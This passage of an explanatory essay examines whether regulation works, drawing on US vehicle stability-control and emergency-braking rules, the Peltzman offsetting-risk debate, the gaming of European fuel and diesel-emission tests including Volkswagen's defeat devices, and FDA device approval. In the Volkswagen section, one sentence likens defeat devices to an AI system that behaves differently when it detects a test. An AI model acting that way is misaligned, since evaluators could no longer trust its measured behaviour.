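Applying the higher share to the 7,024 lives saved in 2011–2015 gives about 2,000 lives. The real number is probably lower because many of the cars counted were from model years before the phase-in, when no rule required the system.

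The 71% baseline may be wrong, for reasons that point in opposite directions. Congress ordered NHTSA in 2005 to set standards for preventing rollovers, so by the summer of 2006 makers knew a rule was coming. Some of the 71% may have been early compliance, in which case the government deserves more credit than it gave itself. But NHTSA had also published rollover ratings for new models since 2001, and these had already led makers to widen some SUVs and fit stability technology to others.

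On the other hand, the 71% was only the plan for one year. The share had nearly tripled between 2003 and 2006, and it would presumably have kept rising after 2011. If makers would have reached 95% by 2016, say, then the rule mostly brought the change forward by a few years, and most of its lasting effect is on the cheap models that would have gone without the longest. NHTSA thought cost would limit voluntary fitting. It estimated that a full system cost $479 per vehicle, including $368 for the antilock brakes it builds on.

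Adoption rates are at least consistent with the rule having mattered for passenger cars. The share with stability control rose from 25% of 2008 models to 47% of 2009 models, the first year of the phase-in, and then to 76% and 92% over the next two model years. The share of light trucks had less room to increase, since 69% of 2008 models already had it.

Even if the rule gets only a quarter of the credit, its benefits were worth far more than its cost. NHTSA estimated that the extra systems would cost about $985 million a year, and that the net cost per life saved (counting injuries as fractions of a life) would be below $450,000. The agency valued preventing a death at $3.75 million. Uncertainty about how many systems makers would have fitted without the rule mostly doesn't change this conclusion. If they would have fitted more, the rule saved fewer lives but also cost less, so the cost per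 life stays about the same.

### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safety rules for cars might save no lives overall. He reasoned that drivers want to arrive quickly as well as safely, so they will drive faster if crashes become less dangerous to them. Belts and padded dashboards may then protect the people inside cars while the faster driving kills more people outside them.

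Peltzman studied the features that the US government made mandatory in the 1960s, including seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn’t*). He concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). His version of the study for a think tank, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), was a little more cautious and found the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

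The logic is sound, and people do behave this way to some degree, but researchers dispute how much. Peltzman used national trends in deaths and tried to account for the economy and other influences, but results from such data can change a lot with the choice of model. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted Peltzman's conclusion with research that had found large reductions in occupant deaths from seat belts and from the designs makers chose to meet the federal standards. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

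Other studies found that drivers did take more risks in response to safety rules. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, concluded that the engineering benefits far outweighed this response. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, thought the response was large enough to weaken the rules' effect on total deaths, though they could not estimate it precisely.

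The later study most favourable to Peltzman is *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006), in which Winston, Maheshri and Mannering combined a survey of 1,307 drivers in Washington State with their accident records for 1992 to 1996. They found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get airbags and antilock brakes, which biases simple comparisons of cars with and without those features. Once they allowed for this, neither feature had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and they inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips.

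That inference goes further than the data allow. Only 16 accidents in the study's sample caused evident injury or worse, far too few to distinguish a useless airbag from a very good one. Airbags are also not meant to prevent collisions, and the study did not measure driving speed.

Stability control offers a cleaner test of Peltzman's idea because Kahane counted real fatal crashes, so the reductions he found are net of any extra crashes caused by drivers taking more risks. Webb's estimate is less useful here because it compares vehicles travelling at the same speed, which hides any tendency to drive faster. Kahane also checked whether vehicles with stability control killed more pedestrians and cyclists, where the harm should appear if Peltzman was right. Those deaths were 5.9% lower for cars, 10.7% higher for light trucks and about 4.7% higher overall, but none of these differences was statistically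 significant. Drivers' risk-taking may have offset a small part of the benefit, but nowhere near all of it.

One likely reason is that drivers can adjust their behavior to a seat belt because they know they are wearing it, but it's harder to adjust to a computer that activates for a second on a wet bend, perhaps without the driver noticing.

### The longer record

Since 1975, NHTSA has checked whether the technologies behind its standards worked. Kahane (2015) combined these evaluations in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* and estimated that safety technologies in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. The estimated number of lives saved per year rose from 115 in 1960 to 27,621 in 2012.

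As background, the death rate per mile in cars and light trucks fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012, from 28,183 deaths over 662 billion miles to 21,696 deaths over 2,653 billion miles.

Regulation doesn't deserve credit for all 613,501 lives. Kahane's model estimates how many people would have died if vehicles had none of the technologies, so the total includes lives saved by equipment that makers fitted before any standard required it, and by improvements that no standard ever required, such as devices that tighten a seat belt in a crash. Belts also save only people who wear them. By 2012, 86% of people did, and many states had passed laws requiring it, which apply to drivers rather than makers.

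NHTSA's estimate for stability control separated the rule's effect from what makers would have done anyway, but no similar estimate covers the whole period. The rule's share was roughly a quarter. If that were typical, standards would account for about 150,000 to 180,000 of the lives saved over the period. There is no strong reason to think it is typical, because makers competed to offer stability control, whereas a maker in the 1960s had less reason to think that buyers would pay for a safer steering column. Even a tenth would be more than 60,000 lives, though, and Peltzman's claim of no effect is very hard to reconcile with Kahane's figures.

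### Why this rule could work

FMVSS 126 addressed a specific way cars fail, with a physical cause that engineers understood. By 2007, before anyone mandated stability control, researchers in Europe, Japan and the United States had compared crashes with and without it and found large reductions. NHTSA therefore had evidence that the remedy worked and did not have to assume that a good process would lead to a safer car.

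It was also hard to comply only on paper. A car either has the sensors and the separate wheel braking or it doesn't, and NHTSA can buy one from a dealer and run the track test. A maker that certified a car without the system would be committing obvious fraud to save a few hundred dollars per car. Makers had little reason to try, since most were already moving toward installing the system, and the great majority of those who commented on the proposal supported it.

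Finally, the effect of electronic stability control showed up in road deaths, and makers had added it model by model, so NHTSA could compare cars with and without it and would have found out if it had done nothing.

### Is emergency braking the next example?

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect a vehicle or pedestrian ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't. It looks like an obvious successor to stability control, but the rule requiring it is in trouble.

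Carmakers agreed to install automatic emergency braking before regulators required it. In 2016, 20 makers pledged to NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, that they would fit it to at least 95% of their light vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now met the last target, for heavier pickups and vans. But the pledge set a low standard, since a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in a single test, at either 12 or 25 mph.

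Congress ordered a binding standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in 2024 as FMVSS 127. It is far more demanding than the pledge. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), its main requirements are that a car avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for an imminent crash with another vehicle at up to 90 mph. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The main industry association called the rule disastrous and challenged it in court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule.

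On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed giving major makers until September 2031, instead of September 2029, to comply with its automatic emergency braking requirement. The agency proposed the delay because the technology has improved less than it expected (NHTSA, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). In preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid a collision at high speed or in low light. The agency is also asking for evidence on cars that brake when nothing is there, which can itself cause crashes. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" (Perez 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The proposal is open for comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule.

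In 2006 most new cars lacked stability control, but existing systems were already good enough to pass the test in FMVSS 126. In 2026 nearly all new cars have emergency braking, but many could not pass the test in FMVSS 127. Almost all of the newer rule's benefit therefore has to come from improving the equipment, which is slower and less certain than putting it in more cars. If the rule succeeds, it will deserve more of the credit than FMVSS 126 did, but not all of it, because IIHS introduced a tougher braking test of its own in 2024 and makers have been improving their systems in response.

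## What happens when firms design for the official test?

Carmakers could easily pass Europe's test for fuel use and exhaust gases without making their cars cleaner or more efficient in everyday driving, whereas the American stability control rule required specific parts as well as a track test. For years Europe tightened the limits but kept the test mild, and the gap between official figures and results on the road grew.

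Carmakers had to pass a test called the New European Driving Cycle to get type approval. The maker paid a testing facility, which put a sample car on rollers. A professional driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments measured the exhaust. The schedule, which every maker knew in advance, was mostly steady cruising with very gentle acceleration, and the test was run at 20 to 30°C. The test produced the fuel consumption figure on the car's label and the official figures for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, a major cause of dirty city air.

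### Fuel ratings after 2007

Until 2007, no European policy depended directly on a car's fuel rating. That year the EU announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each maker's new cars, which it began to enforce in 2012. A car's carbon dioxide emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns, so the limit was in effect a fuel consumption standard. Makers that left their cars unchanged would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per vehicle. France, Spain, Germany and the Netherlands also began to tax cars according to the same ratings.

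Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared these ratings with drivers' fuel purchases, using data from a Dutch fuel-card company. At each fill-up, the card recorded the number plate and the litres bought, and the driver typed in the odometer reading. A driver who buys 45 litres after driving 671 km has used about 6.7 litres per 100 km. If the car's official rating is 5 litres, the gap is 34%. After unreliable entries were removed, the data covered 24 million fill-ups by 266,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015.

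For models released between 1998 and 2006, the gap between real and official fuel consumption was 12% to 20%, which may only mean that cars use more fuel in Dutch traffic than they did in the test. For 2014 models, the gap was almost 55%. The average official rating fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km for 2006 models to less than 4 for 2014 models, but real consumption fell only from 6.5 to 5.9 litres after 2008. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the apparent gains since the policy began did not occur on the road.

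Most of these drivers had company cars and did not pay for fuel, so they may have driven less carefully than other people. That could inflate the gap in any one year, but it would not explain why the gap grew. A more serious weakness is that the rule applied to every maker at once, which left no unregulated group for comparison. Reynaert and Sallee adjusted for season, distance driven, car model and the location of the fuel station, and the gap still widened sharply every time. They call their evidence suggestive, but could not think of a plausible alternative explanation. They also cite firmer causal evidence from Japan, where Tanaka (2017) could compare cars just above and just below fixed thresholds in the fuel standard.

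Carmakers often used simple methods to improve their test results. European rules did not expressly forbid modifying the test car. According to press and industry accounts, carmakers removed optional equipment, taped over the seams in the bodywork, took off side mirrors and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to run efficiently at the exact speeds in the test schedule. American rules specify the test car and the procedure much more explicitly.

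The gap widened at all ten of the brands with the most data, and the differences between models did not grow, as one would expect if makers had learned tricks and applied them to everything they sold. Makers pay only once to work out how to prepare a test car, but they pay for a more efficient engine in every car they build.

### Who gained from the false ratings?

Car buyers paid for more fuel than the label led them to expect, but Reynaert and Sallee concluded that buyers probably still gained on balance, even if the ratings fooled them completely.

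To meet the standard honestly, a maker has to add fuel-saving technology or raise the price of cars that use a lot of fuel to steer people toward economical ones, and buyers lose something either way. A maker that gets the same rating by taping up a test car avoids most of that cost, and competition pushes it to pass some of the saving on to buyers.

Reynaert and Sallee simulated test gaming in a model of the Dutch car market, under a rule that every maker must cut its average fuel rating by 5%. When makers complied honestly by changing prices, the median price rose by €1,860. When they complied entirely by gaming the test, buyers were about €215 per household better off than under honest compliance. They gained €232 from lower prices and lost €17 from choosing the wrong car because of a false label.

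These results come from a model. Reynaert and Sallee also looked for an effect of gaming on actual car prices, but the results were too noisy to show one. The conclusion also depends on the rule being costly for buyers. In a scenario where fuel-saving technology was cheap enough to pay for itself, gaming cost buyers about €375 per household because they missed out on savings they would have valued. Without any rule, gaming let makers charge more for cars that seemed better than they were, and buyers lost €24.

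The main loss fell on people who were not buying the cars. Reynaert and Sallee valued the emissions cuts that existed only on paper at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014, assuming that a ton of carbon dioxide does $40 of damage. Most of that damage will fall on future generations and on people other than European car buyers. Gaming can even cause a rule to raise total emissions, because buyers who believe that cars have become cheaper to run may buy more of them.

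Honest carmakers would also have lost profit. In the simulation, the only maker to comply honestly earned 16% less, while the only maker to cheat earned 38% more. Without the standard, those figures were 10% and 20%. So the standard increased the reward for gaming, and competition spread the practice. Reynaert and Sallee suspect that makers also felt safer because so many others were gaming the test, since a regulator can hardly take most new cars off the market at once.

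They point out that a fuel tax would have avoided this problem, because drivers pay it on every litre they burn, regardless of the figure on the label.

### Diesel limits fell but diesel emissions did not

Diesel cars had to meet the limit for nitrogen oxides in the same laboratory test. The EU tightened this limit in numbered steps, from Euro 1 in 1992 to Euro 6 in 2014. *Impact of improved regulation of real-world NOx emissions from diesel passenger cars* (Miller and Franco, 2016) compared the limits with estimates of what the cars emitted on the road.

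| Standard | Starting year | Limit for diesel cars (mg/km) | Estimated road emissions (mg/km) | Road emissions as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 3 | 2000 | 500 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Euro 4 | 2005 | 250 | 800 | 3.2 |
| Euro 5 | 2009 | 180 | 800 | 4.4 |
| Euro 6 (before the road test) | 2014 | 80 | 450–600 | 5.6–7.5 |

The limit fell by 84%, and road emissions by about half at best.

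Bernard, Tietge and colleagues (2018), in *Determination of real-world emissions from passenger vehicles using remote sensing data*, had far more measurements, pooling over 700,000 readings taken in five European countries between 2011 and 2017. Remote sensing shines a beam of light across the road and measures how much of it a passing car's exhaust absorbs, while a record of the number plate identifies the model. Each reading captures only about a second of driving, but a single site can measure thousands of cars a day without affecting how people drive. The number of diesel readings ranged from 3,402 for Euro 2 cars to 57,883 for Euro 5, and nitrogen oxide emissions hardly fell between those two standards. Every group of similar Euro 5 diesels averaged at least twice the limit, and the worst averaged 18 times the limit.

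Petrol cars took the same easy test, but their road emissions fell roughly in line with the limits. Their catalytic converters control nitrogen oxides well in ordinary driving. The equipment for diesels adds to running costs when it works properly. One type raises fuel use by 3% to 4%, and another needs regular refills of a fluid called AdBlue. The weak test therefore did the most damage where meeting the limits on the road was expensive.

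Miller and Franco note that the Euro 5 nitrogen oxide limit was only 28% lower than the Euro 4 limit, so some makers' diesels could pass the laboratory test without dedicated treatment equipment. Euro 6 forced most makers to install it, but many did not use it fully on the road.

### Volkswagen and everyone else

In September 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting its diesels with a defeat device, software that recognised an official test and switched the engine to a cleaner mode while the test lasted. Recognising a test is not difficult in principle, since the wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel stays still, and the speed follows a published schedule. Evaluators of AI systems face a similar problem if a system behaves differently when it detects a test.

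A carmaker can get much the same result without detecting the test, by setting the exhaust controls to work well in the conditions the test covers and to do less in others. Bernard and colleagues found that Euro 6 diesels emitted much more nitrogen oxide below 12°C and when the engine was working harder than it ever did in the official cycle. They saw no technical need for the increase at such mild temperatures. In 12 road tests of one Hyundai engine, all at 21 to 25°C, Dutch investigators measured 310 mg/km. Remote sensing of the same engine at 9 to 34°C gave 1,300 mg/km.

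*Does the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) really fail to capture the NOx emissions of diesel cars in Europe?* summarises tests that German, French and British authorities ran after the diesel emissions scandal. Nearly all of the 56 Euro 5 and 78 Euro 6 diesels passed in the laboratory. On the road, the Euro 5 cars emitted an average of 809 mg/km of NOx and the Euro 6 cars 377 mg/km, both more than four times their limits. The cars followed the same speed schedule in both tests, so the gentleness of that schedule can't explain the difference. Manufacturers blamed the weather, which averaged 10°C. But 16% of the Euro 6 cars stayed under their 80 mg/km limit on the road, so the limit was achievable.

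Carmakers argued that reducing exhaust treatment in cold weather was legal because it protected engines from clogging and ageing. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected most of this defence, ruling that only an immediate risk of damage that creates a specific danger while driving can justify a defeat device. Some calibrations the industry had treated as legal were therefore probably illegal, although carmakers did not need to break the law to sell a Euro 5 diesel that passed in the laboratory and polluted heavily on the road.

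It is hard to say how many makers used defeat devices. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group that advises environmental regulators, reviewed about 1,400 government tests of diesels approved before the road test was introduced. ICCT's *Reassessment of excess NOx from European diesel cars* classed emissions above one threshold as "suspicious" and above a higher one as "extreme". Depending on the source of the data, 77% to 100% of the tests or vehicles were suspicious and 40% to 75% were extreme. High emissions show that the controls were not working well, but not why, so these shares are not a count of defeat devices. Still, they make it implausible that Volkswagen was an isolated case. Volkswagen's Euro 6 diesels were among the least polluting in the data that Bernard and colleagues collected, yet they emitted more than four times the limit.

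### Taking the test onto the road

The European Commission's scientists had been studying road tests since 2007, well before the scandal added political pressure. From September 1, 2017, a new model had to pass the Real Driving Emissions test. Testers fit the car with a portable exhaust analyser and drive it on ordinary roads, typically for about 90 minutes. Traffic and weather differ on every drive, so the maker cannot tune the engine to a known schedule. However, a drive counts only if the temperature, altitude and driving style fall within permitted ranges.

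Portable instruments are less precise than laboratory ones, so the EU gave carmakers a margin called the conformity factor. The limit for diesels stayed at 80 mg/km in the laboratory, but on the road a car could emit up to that limit multiplied by the factor. The first factor, 2.1, allowed 168 mg/km. It then fell to 1.43 (about 114 mg/km) and, in September 2023, to 1.1 (88 mg/km). Cars approved under the first factor are labelled Euro 6d-TEMP, and those approved under the second are labelled Euro 6d.

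The EU also replaced the old laboratory test with a more realistic one in 2017, mainly to make the fuel figures more accurate. Reynaert and Sallee's data end in 2015, so they do not cover the new test's effect on the fuel gap.

### What the cars emitted afterwards

The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) reports that since 2015 the Commission's laboratory has road-tested 117 petrol and diesel cars already in use. About 90 had gone through the road test before sale, and all of those met the road limits. Most of the older diesels far exceeded the limits that applied to them.

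But the Joint Research Centre used the kind of test that makers had designed the newer cars to pass, so measurements of ordinary drivers who had not volunteered are a better check.

In *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon*, Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues (2025) followed vehicles on Slovenian roads in an instrumented car in 2011, 2017 and 2023, sampling each vehicle's exhaust for about 90 seconds. The median diesel car from the last group approved without a road test emitted 7.12 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilogram of fuel. For those approved with the road test, the median was 86% lower, at about 1 gram. The sample was small, with 170 diesel vehicles in 2017 and 122 in 2023, spread over all the Euro standards.

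Larger remote-sensing studies also found that newer diesels emit less. The TRUE Initiative (2021), which ICCT helped to found, measured passing cars in Brussels and found that Euro 6d-TEMP diesels emitted 63% less, and Euro 6d diesels 74% less, than earlier Euro 6 diesels. In *Detected or not?*, Yang, Rushton and Tate (2025) analysed 359,502 measurements of cars, taken in Switzerland, Italy, Poland and the Czech Republic between 2021 and 2023. Typical emissions from the newest diesels were so low that the instruments could barely distinguish them from zero. Yang and colleagues estimated the measurement noise from readings of electric cars and petrol hybrids, which emit little or no nitrogen oxide. The newest diesels' emissions were low even in Krakow, where the median temperature was 5.7°C, far colder than in the old laboratory test.

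Yang and colleagues' "typical" car is the most common one, so a minority of very dirty cars hardly affects their result. But among the diesels in the Slovenian study in 2023, the worst tenth produced 29% of the nitrogen oxides. Some owners also disable the exhaust treatment to save on AdBlue, which a test before sale can't prevent.

Makers can design for the new test too, though they have less to gain from it. *On-road emissions of passenger cars beyond the boundary conditions* measured cars with portable instruments both inside and outside the conditions the road test allows. Three Euro 6d-TEMP diesels had median emissions of 34 mg/km on a city route, but 318 mg/km when the driver accelerated hard. Seven older diesels emitted 617 mg/km in hard driving, so the newer cars were cleaner there too, but still far above the limit. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a good part of the improvement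 depends on staying roughly within the conditions the test covers.

### How much of the fall did the road test cause?

In September 2017 the test for diesels became realistic, while the laboratory limit stayed at 80 mg/km. In almost every other case in which emissions fell, regulators had tightened the limit and might also have changed how they checked it. The 2017 change therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the test.

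The road test's effect is hard to separate completely from that of Volkswagen's fines, bad publicity and recalls, which came in the same few years. Hooftman (2020) measured diesel vans in Flanders that did not yet have to pass a road test and found that they also became cleaner from Euro 6 onwards. Hooftman credits public attention after the scandal. Bernard and colleagues found that average emissions of Euro 6 diesel cars fell by about 200 mg/km between the 2014 and 2017 models, although none of those cars had passed the road test.

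Some of that early fall may still be an effect of the rule, because makers knew the road test was coming, for vans as well as cars, and they design engines years ahead. Publicity alone did not bring diesels within the limit. Two years after the scandal broke, the 2017 models in Bernard and colleagues' data still emitted well over both 80 and 168 mg/km. The pattern in *On-road emissions of passenger cars beyond the boundary conditions* also suggests that makers were responding to the test, since a maker worried mainly about its reputation would have little reason to let emissions climb in hard driving.

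The recalls probably make the road test look less effective than it was, because repairs made older cars cleaner and so narrowed the difference between old and new. The EU and its member states recalled 8.5 million cars, all from before the road test, and by July 2018 Volkswagen had repaired about 80% of its share. Ageing could make the test look more effective, because older exhaust systems may have deteriorated by the time they are measured. But ageing can't explain much of the difference, since the Euro 6 diesels that Bernard and colleagues measured were 1.3 years old on average and already emitted several times the limit.

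Enforcement changed too. Since 2016, makers have had to declare any setting that weakens the exhaust controls outside the conditions of the road test, and since 2020 the Commission has been responsible for checking cars already on the road. The Joint Research Centre says it has found no evidence of a defeat device since then. These checks depend on the road test, because nearly all the cars involved in the scandal would have passed a laboratory check on the old cycle.

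The improvement was larger than specialists expected. In 2016 Miller and Franco predicted that the road test, as the rules then stood, would cut diesel emissions only from 5.7 times the limit to about 4 times. The EU later strengthened the rules, which accounts for some of the difference. Makers may also have left a wide safety margin because they could no longer predict the exact conditions in which their cars would be tested. *How clean are current diesel vehicles*, from the German motoring club ADAC, reported that Euro 6d-TEMP and Euro 6d diesels averaged 52 mg/km in the club's laboratory tests and exceeded 80 mg/km only after a cold start at -7°C.

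## Does checking a medical device before sale make it safer?

A regulator that doubts a car's official emissions can buy the car and measure its exhaust on the road. Nobody can check a heart implant that way, because a fault may take years to appear and patients are the ones who discover it. Governments therefore rely heavily on checks before sale. But these checks cost money, and patients go without the device until the checks are finished. Peltzman, the economist who doubted that car safety rules saved lives, had made a similar complaint about American drug approval in 1973.

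### Three classes of device

In the United States, the FDA is responsible for checking medical devices before sale. It gained its main powers over devices in 1976, after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield injured several thousand women. The agency sorts device types into three classes by risk. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) gives the share of types in each class.

| Class | Example | Share of device types | Usual requirement before sale |
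|---|---|---|---|
| I | Tongue depressor | 41% | Register with the FDA |
| II | Infusion pump | 56% | Show equivalence to a device already on sale |
| III | Coronary stent | 2% | Provide clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness |

For a Class II device, the maker usually submits laboratory tests and perhaps a small clinical study, and the FDA decides whether the device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one. The older device may have reached the market the same way, so a chain of equivalent devices can lead back to one that nobody tested in a clinical trial. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, criticised this route in 2011 as insufficient to ensure safety. Class II devices may also have to meet "special controls", which are standards or other requirements for one type of device.

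Class III devices generally need randomised trials, which for stents can involve thousands of patients. A markedly new kind of device normally starts in this class because its risks are unknown. In a survey of 204 mostly young firms, the reported cost of dealing with the FDA averaged $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device. The firms may have had an interest in overstating these figures.

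The EU also has a strict class for devices such as stents, but it has demanded less evidence than the FDA. A notified body checks that the device is likely to be safe and will perform as intended. A stent could pass by holding an artery open, whereas the FDA also considers how often patients later need another operation. The EU has tightened its rules since the studies below collected their data, partly because of the scandal over faulty PIP breast implants.

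### Devices that reached Europe first

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 62 of the 232 devices that reached Europe first (27%) had a safety alert or recall, against 11 of the 77 that reached the United States first (14%). After adjusting for device type, approval route, company size and timing, they estimated that devices that reached Europe first had 2.9 times the rate of alerts or recalls (hazard ratio 2.9, 95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). The interval is wide because few devices that reached the United States first had alerts or recalls.

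The order of approval is a crude measure of how strict the check was. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that 40% of the devices approved in both the EU and the US reached the American market by showing equivalence. The median delay was one month for those devices and 36 months for devices that needed a full new approval. Of the 232 devices that reached Europe first, 103 never gained American approval during the study. Some of their makers may have known they could not satisfy the FDA, in which case the American check worked, but others may just have had no American sales force.

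Makers may also launch their least proven designs in Europe because launching there is easier, and those designs would have more trouble under any regulator. The number of alerts depends on how willing makers and regulators are to issue them. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, describes a British study in which makers' safety notices rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Worsening devices surely cannot explain all of that twelvefold rise.

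Boston Consulting Group found no difference in recalls between the United States and Europe for devices sold in both. But that comparison leaves out devices sold only in Europe, where a weak check would do the most harm. The FDA responded by citing 12 devices that Europe had approved and it had not. Four had seriously harmed patients, and the other eight would have failed the FDA's effectiveness standard. Because the FDA picked these cases itself, they show that a lighter check can let bad devices through, but not how often it does.

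Another study looked only at American reviews. *Longer Review Times Associated With Fewer Adverse Events for High-Risk Heart Devices* (Mezher, 2017) describes an analysis of 106 devices that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2010. Devices with longer reviews had fewer and less serious reports of harm in their first four years. The FDA presumably spent longest on the devices that worried it most, which should have produced the opposite pattern, so the result deserves some weight. But only 48 of the devices had any reports, and devices that took longer to approve may have had fewer because they sold less.

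Comparing recalls between Class II and Class III devices is less informative, because riskier devices go through the stricter check. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* lists studies with conflicting findings on which route leads to more recalls.

### What European doctors learned from American trials

In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) asked whether the extra American testing is worth the delay. They studied coronary stents, the mesh tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries, using monthly sales at 788 hospitals in the United States and five European countries from 2004 to 2013.

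European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, compared with 11 for American doctors. Stents sold in both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier on average. But American doctors had more trial evidence about the stents they implanted. Makers had published a trial before launch for about 86% of the stents sold in the United States and 20% of those sold in Europe. The median number of patients studied was 1,313 for the American stents and 280 for the European ones.

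Some stents were already on sale in Europe while their makers ran the large trials that the FDA required, and others never went through such trials. If the trials produced useful knowledge, European doctors should have become surer about the stents on trial and used them more. Over two years, use of a typical stent on trial nearly tripled relative to the number of patients who received no stent, while use of other stents rose by about half. The difference isn't statistically significant, so the sales figures alone can't show whether the trials produced useful knowledge.

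Two other findings support the idea that doctors were learning from the trials. A stent called CoStar looked promising in small early studies, but the large trial for the FDA found it less effective than existing stents, and its European market share collapsed. Grennan and Town also found no sign of learning for the balloons that surgeons use to widen arteries, which face similar rules in the US and Europe.

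To estimate how much testing would be best, they built a model of the stent market in which doctors dislike uncertainty and avoid a stent with little evidence behind it, even if it might be good. A longer trial enrols more patients and measures quality more precisely, but it costs the maker more and delays the launch. The best trial ends when the expense and delay of another month would outweigh the value of the extra knowledge to patients, hospitals and makers together.

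That point was at least 16 to 17 months beyond what the EU required. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best policy in the model, while Europe could have raised the total benefit from stents by 3% to 7% by requiring more testing. Europe's benefit from stents would have fallen by 6.4% if the United States had tested as lightly as Europe did.

Both regions already required similar engineering evidence, so these estimates measure the value of extra evidence about how well a stent works, not the value of having a safety check at all. For stents, effectiveness and safety are hard to separate, because a stent that works badly sends the patient back for another operation. Grennan and Town inferred value from doctors' choices, not patients' outcomes. They also left out how testing affects whether firms invent new devices, and that effect is large.

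### When the FDA relaxed its checks

The FDA sometimes moves a device type to a less regulated class once it understands the risks better. Rogers used a stacked difference-in-differences design to compare reclassified device types with similar types that stayed in their class.

Rogers stacked the data because the moves happened in different years. An ordinary analysis can compare devices that move later with devices that have already moved. Suppose contact lenses move in 1994 and patents on them keep climbing for ten years. A scanner that moves in 2000 will then seem to gain few patents, because patents on the lenses it is compared with are still rising. To avoid this, Rogers built a separate dataset for each move, containing one device type that moved and a set of types that had not, then stacked the datasets and estimated an average effect.

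Rogers compared the device types that moved with three other groups. Rogers preferred the first, which contained types with similar numbers of patents or injury reports in the preceding five years. The second contained devices for similar conditions, such as extended-wear contact lenses, which stayed in Class III when daily-wear lenses moved to Class II. The third contained types that the FDA moved only after the study period. Before the moves, the types that moved and the matched types followed similar trends.

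The FDA moved 12 device types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses, spinal fusion implants and digital mammography machines. Patent filings for these types rose by about 140%, and submissions of new devices rose by about 315%. Submissions from the firms with the least experience of FDA procedures rose by roughly 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. That fits the common complaint that heavy approval rules protect experienced firms.

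Rogers reports no consistent, statistically significant change in serious harm after these moves, but the estimates are not very reassuring. With the preferred comparison group, reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year per device type, from an average of 0.25, a statistically significant increase. The increases were about as large but less certain with the other two groups. With an alternative estimation method, the increase was significant for all three. Reported deaths rose by nearly one a year with the preferred group, and this increase was borderline significant.

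More products were on sale after the moves, so more patients were probably using them. Rogers could link only 3 of the 12 device types to insurance claims, too few to adjust for how many patients used them. So it is unclear whether the devices became more dangerous or just more common.

In a rough tally of costs and benefits, Rogers weighs one extra death a year per device type, valued at $10.8 million, against patented inventions worth $32 million. The estimate for deaths is uncertain, ranging from a small fall to an increase of 2.4 a year. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier version of the paper, Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution questioned how Rogers had valued the inventions.

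### Did dropping the check prevent injuries?

In 1996 and 1998 the FDA moved many device types, including hospital beds and ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I. Their makers no longer had to show equivalence before selling a new model. Reported hospitalisations were then 61% to 71% lower than expected from the comparison groups, and deaths perhaps 40% to 70% lower. Patents that mentioned safety also became more common.

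With the preferred comparison group, the estimated fall in hospitalisations was 1.77 a year per device type, but the types that moved had averaged only 0.14 a year before the move, so they can't have fallen by that much. The estimate arose because reports rose sharply for the comparison devices and much less for the devices that moved.

Fiedler suggested that the rise likely came from the growth of the FDA's adverse event database, which began taking reports from hospitals and other facilities in 1991, from distributors and voluntary reporters in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996, just as the FDA was moving many of these devices. A database that captures very few events can also hide real differences between devices.

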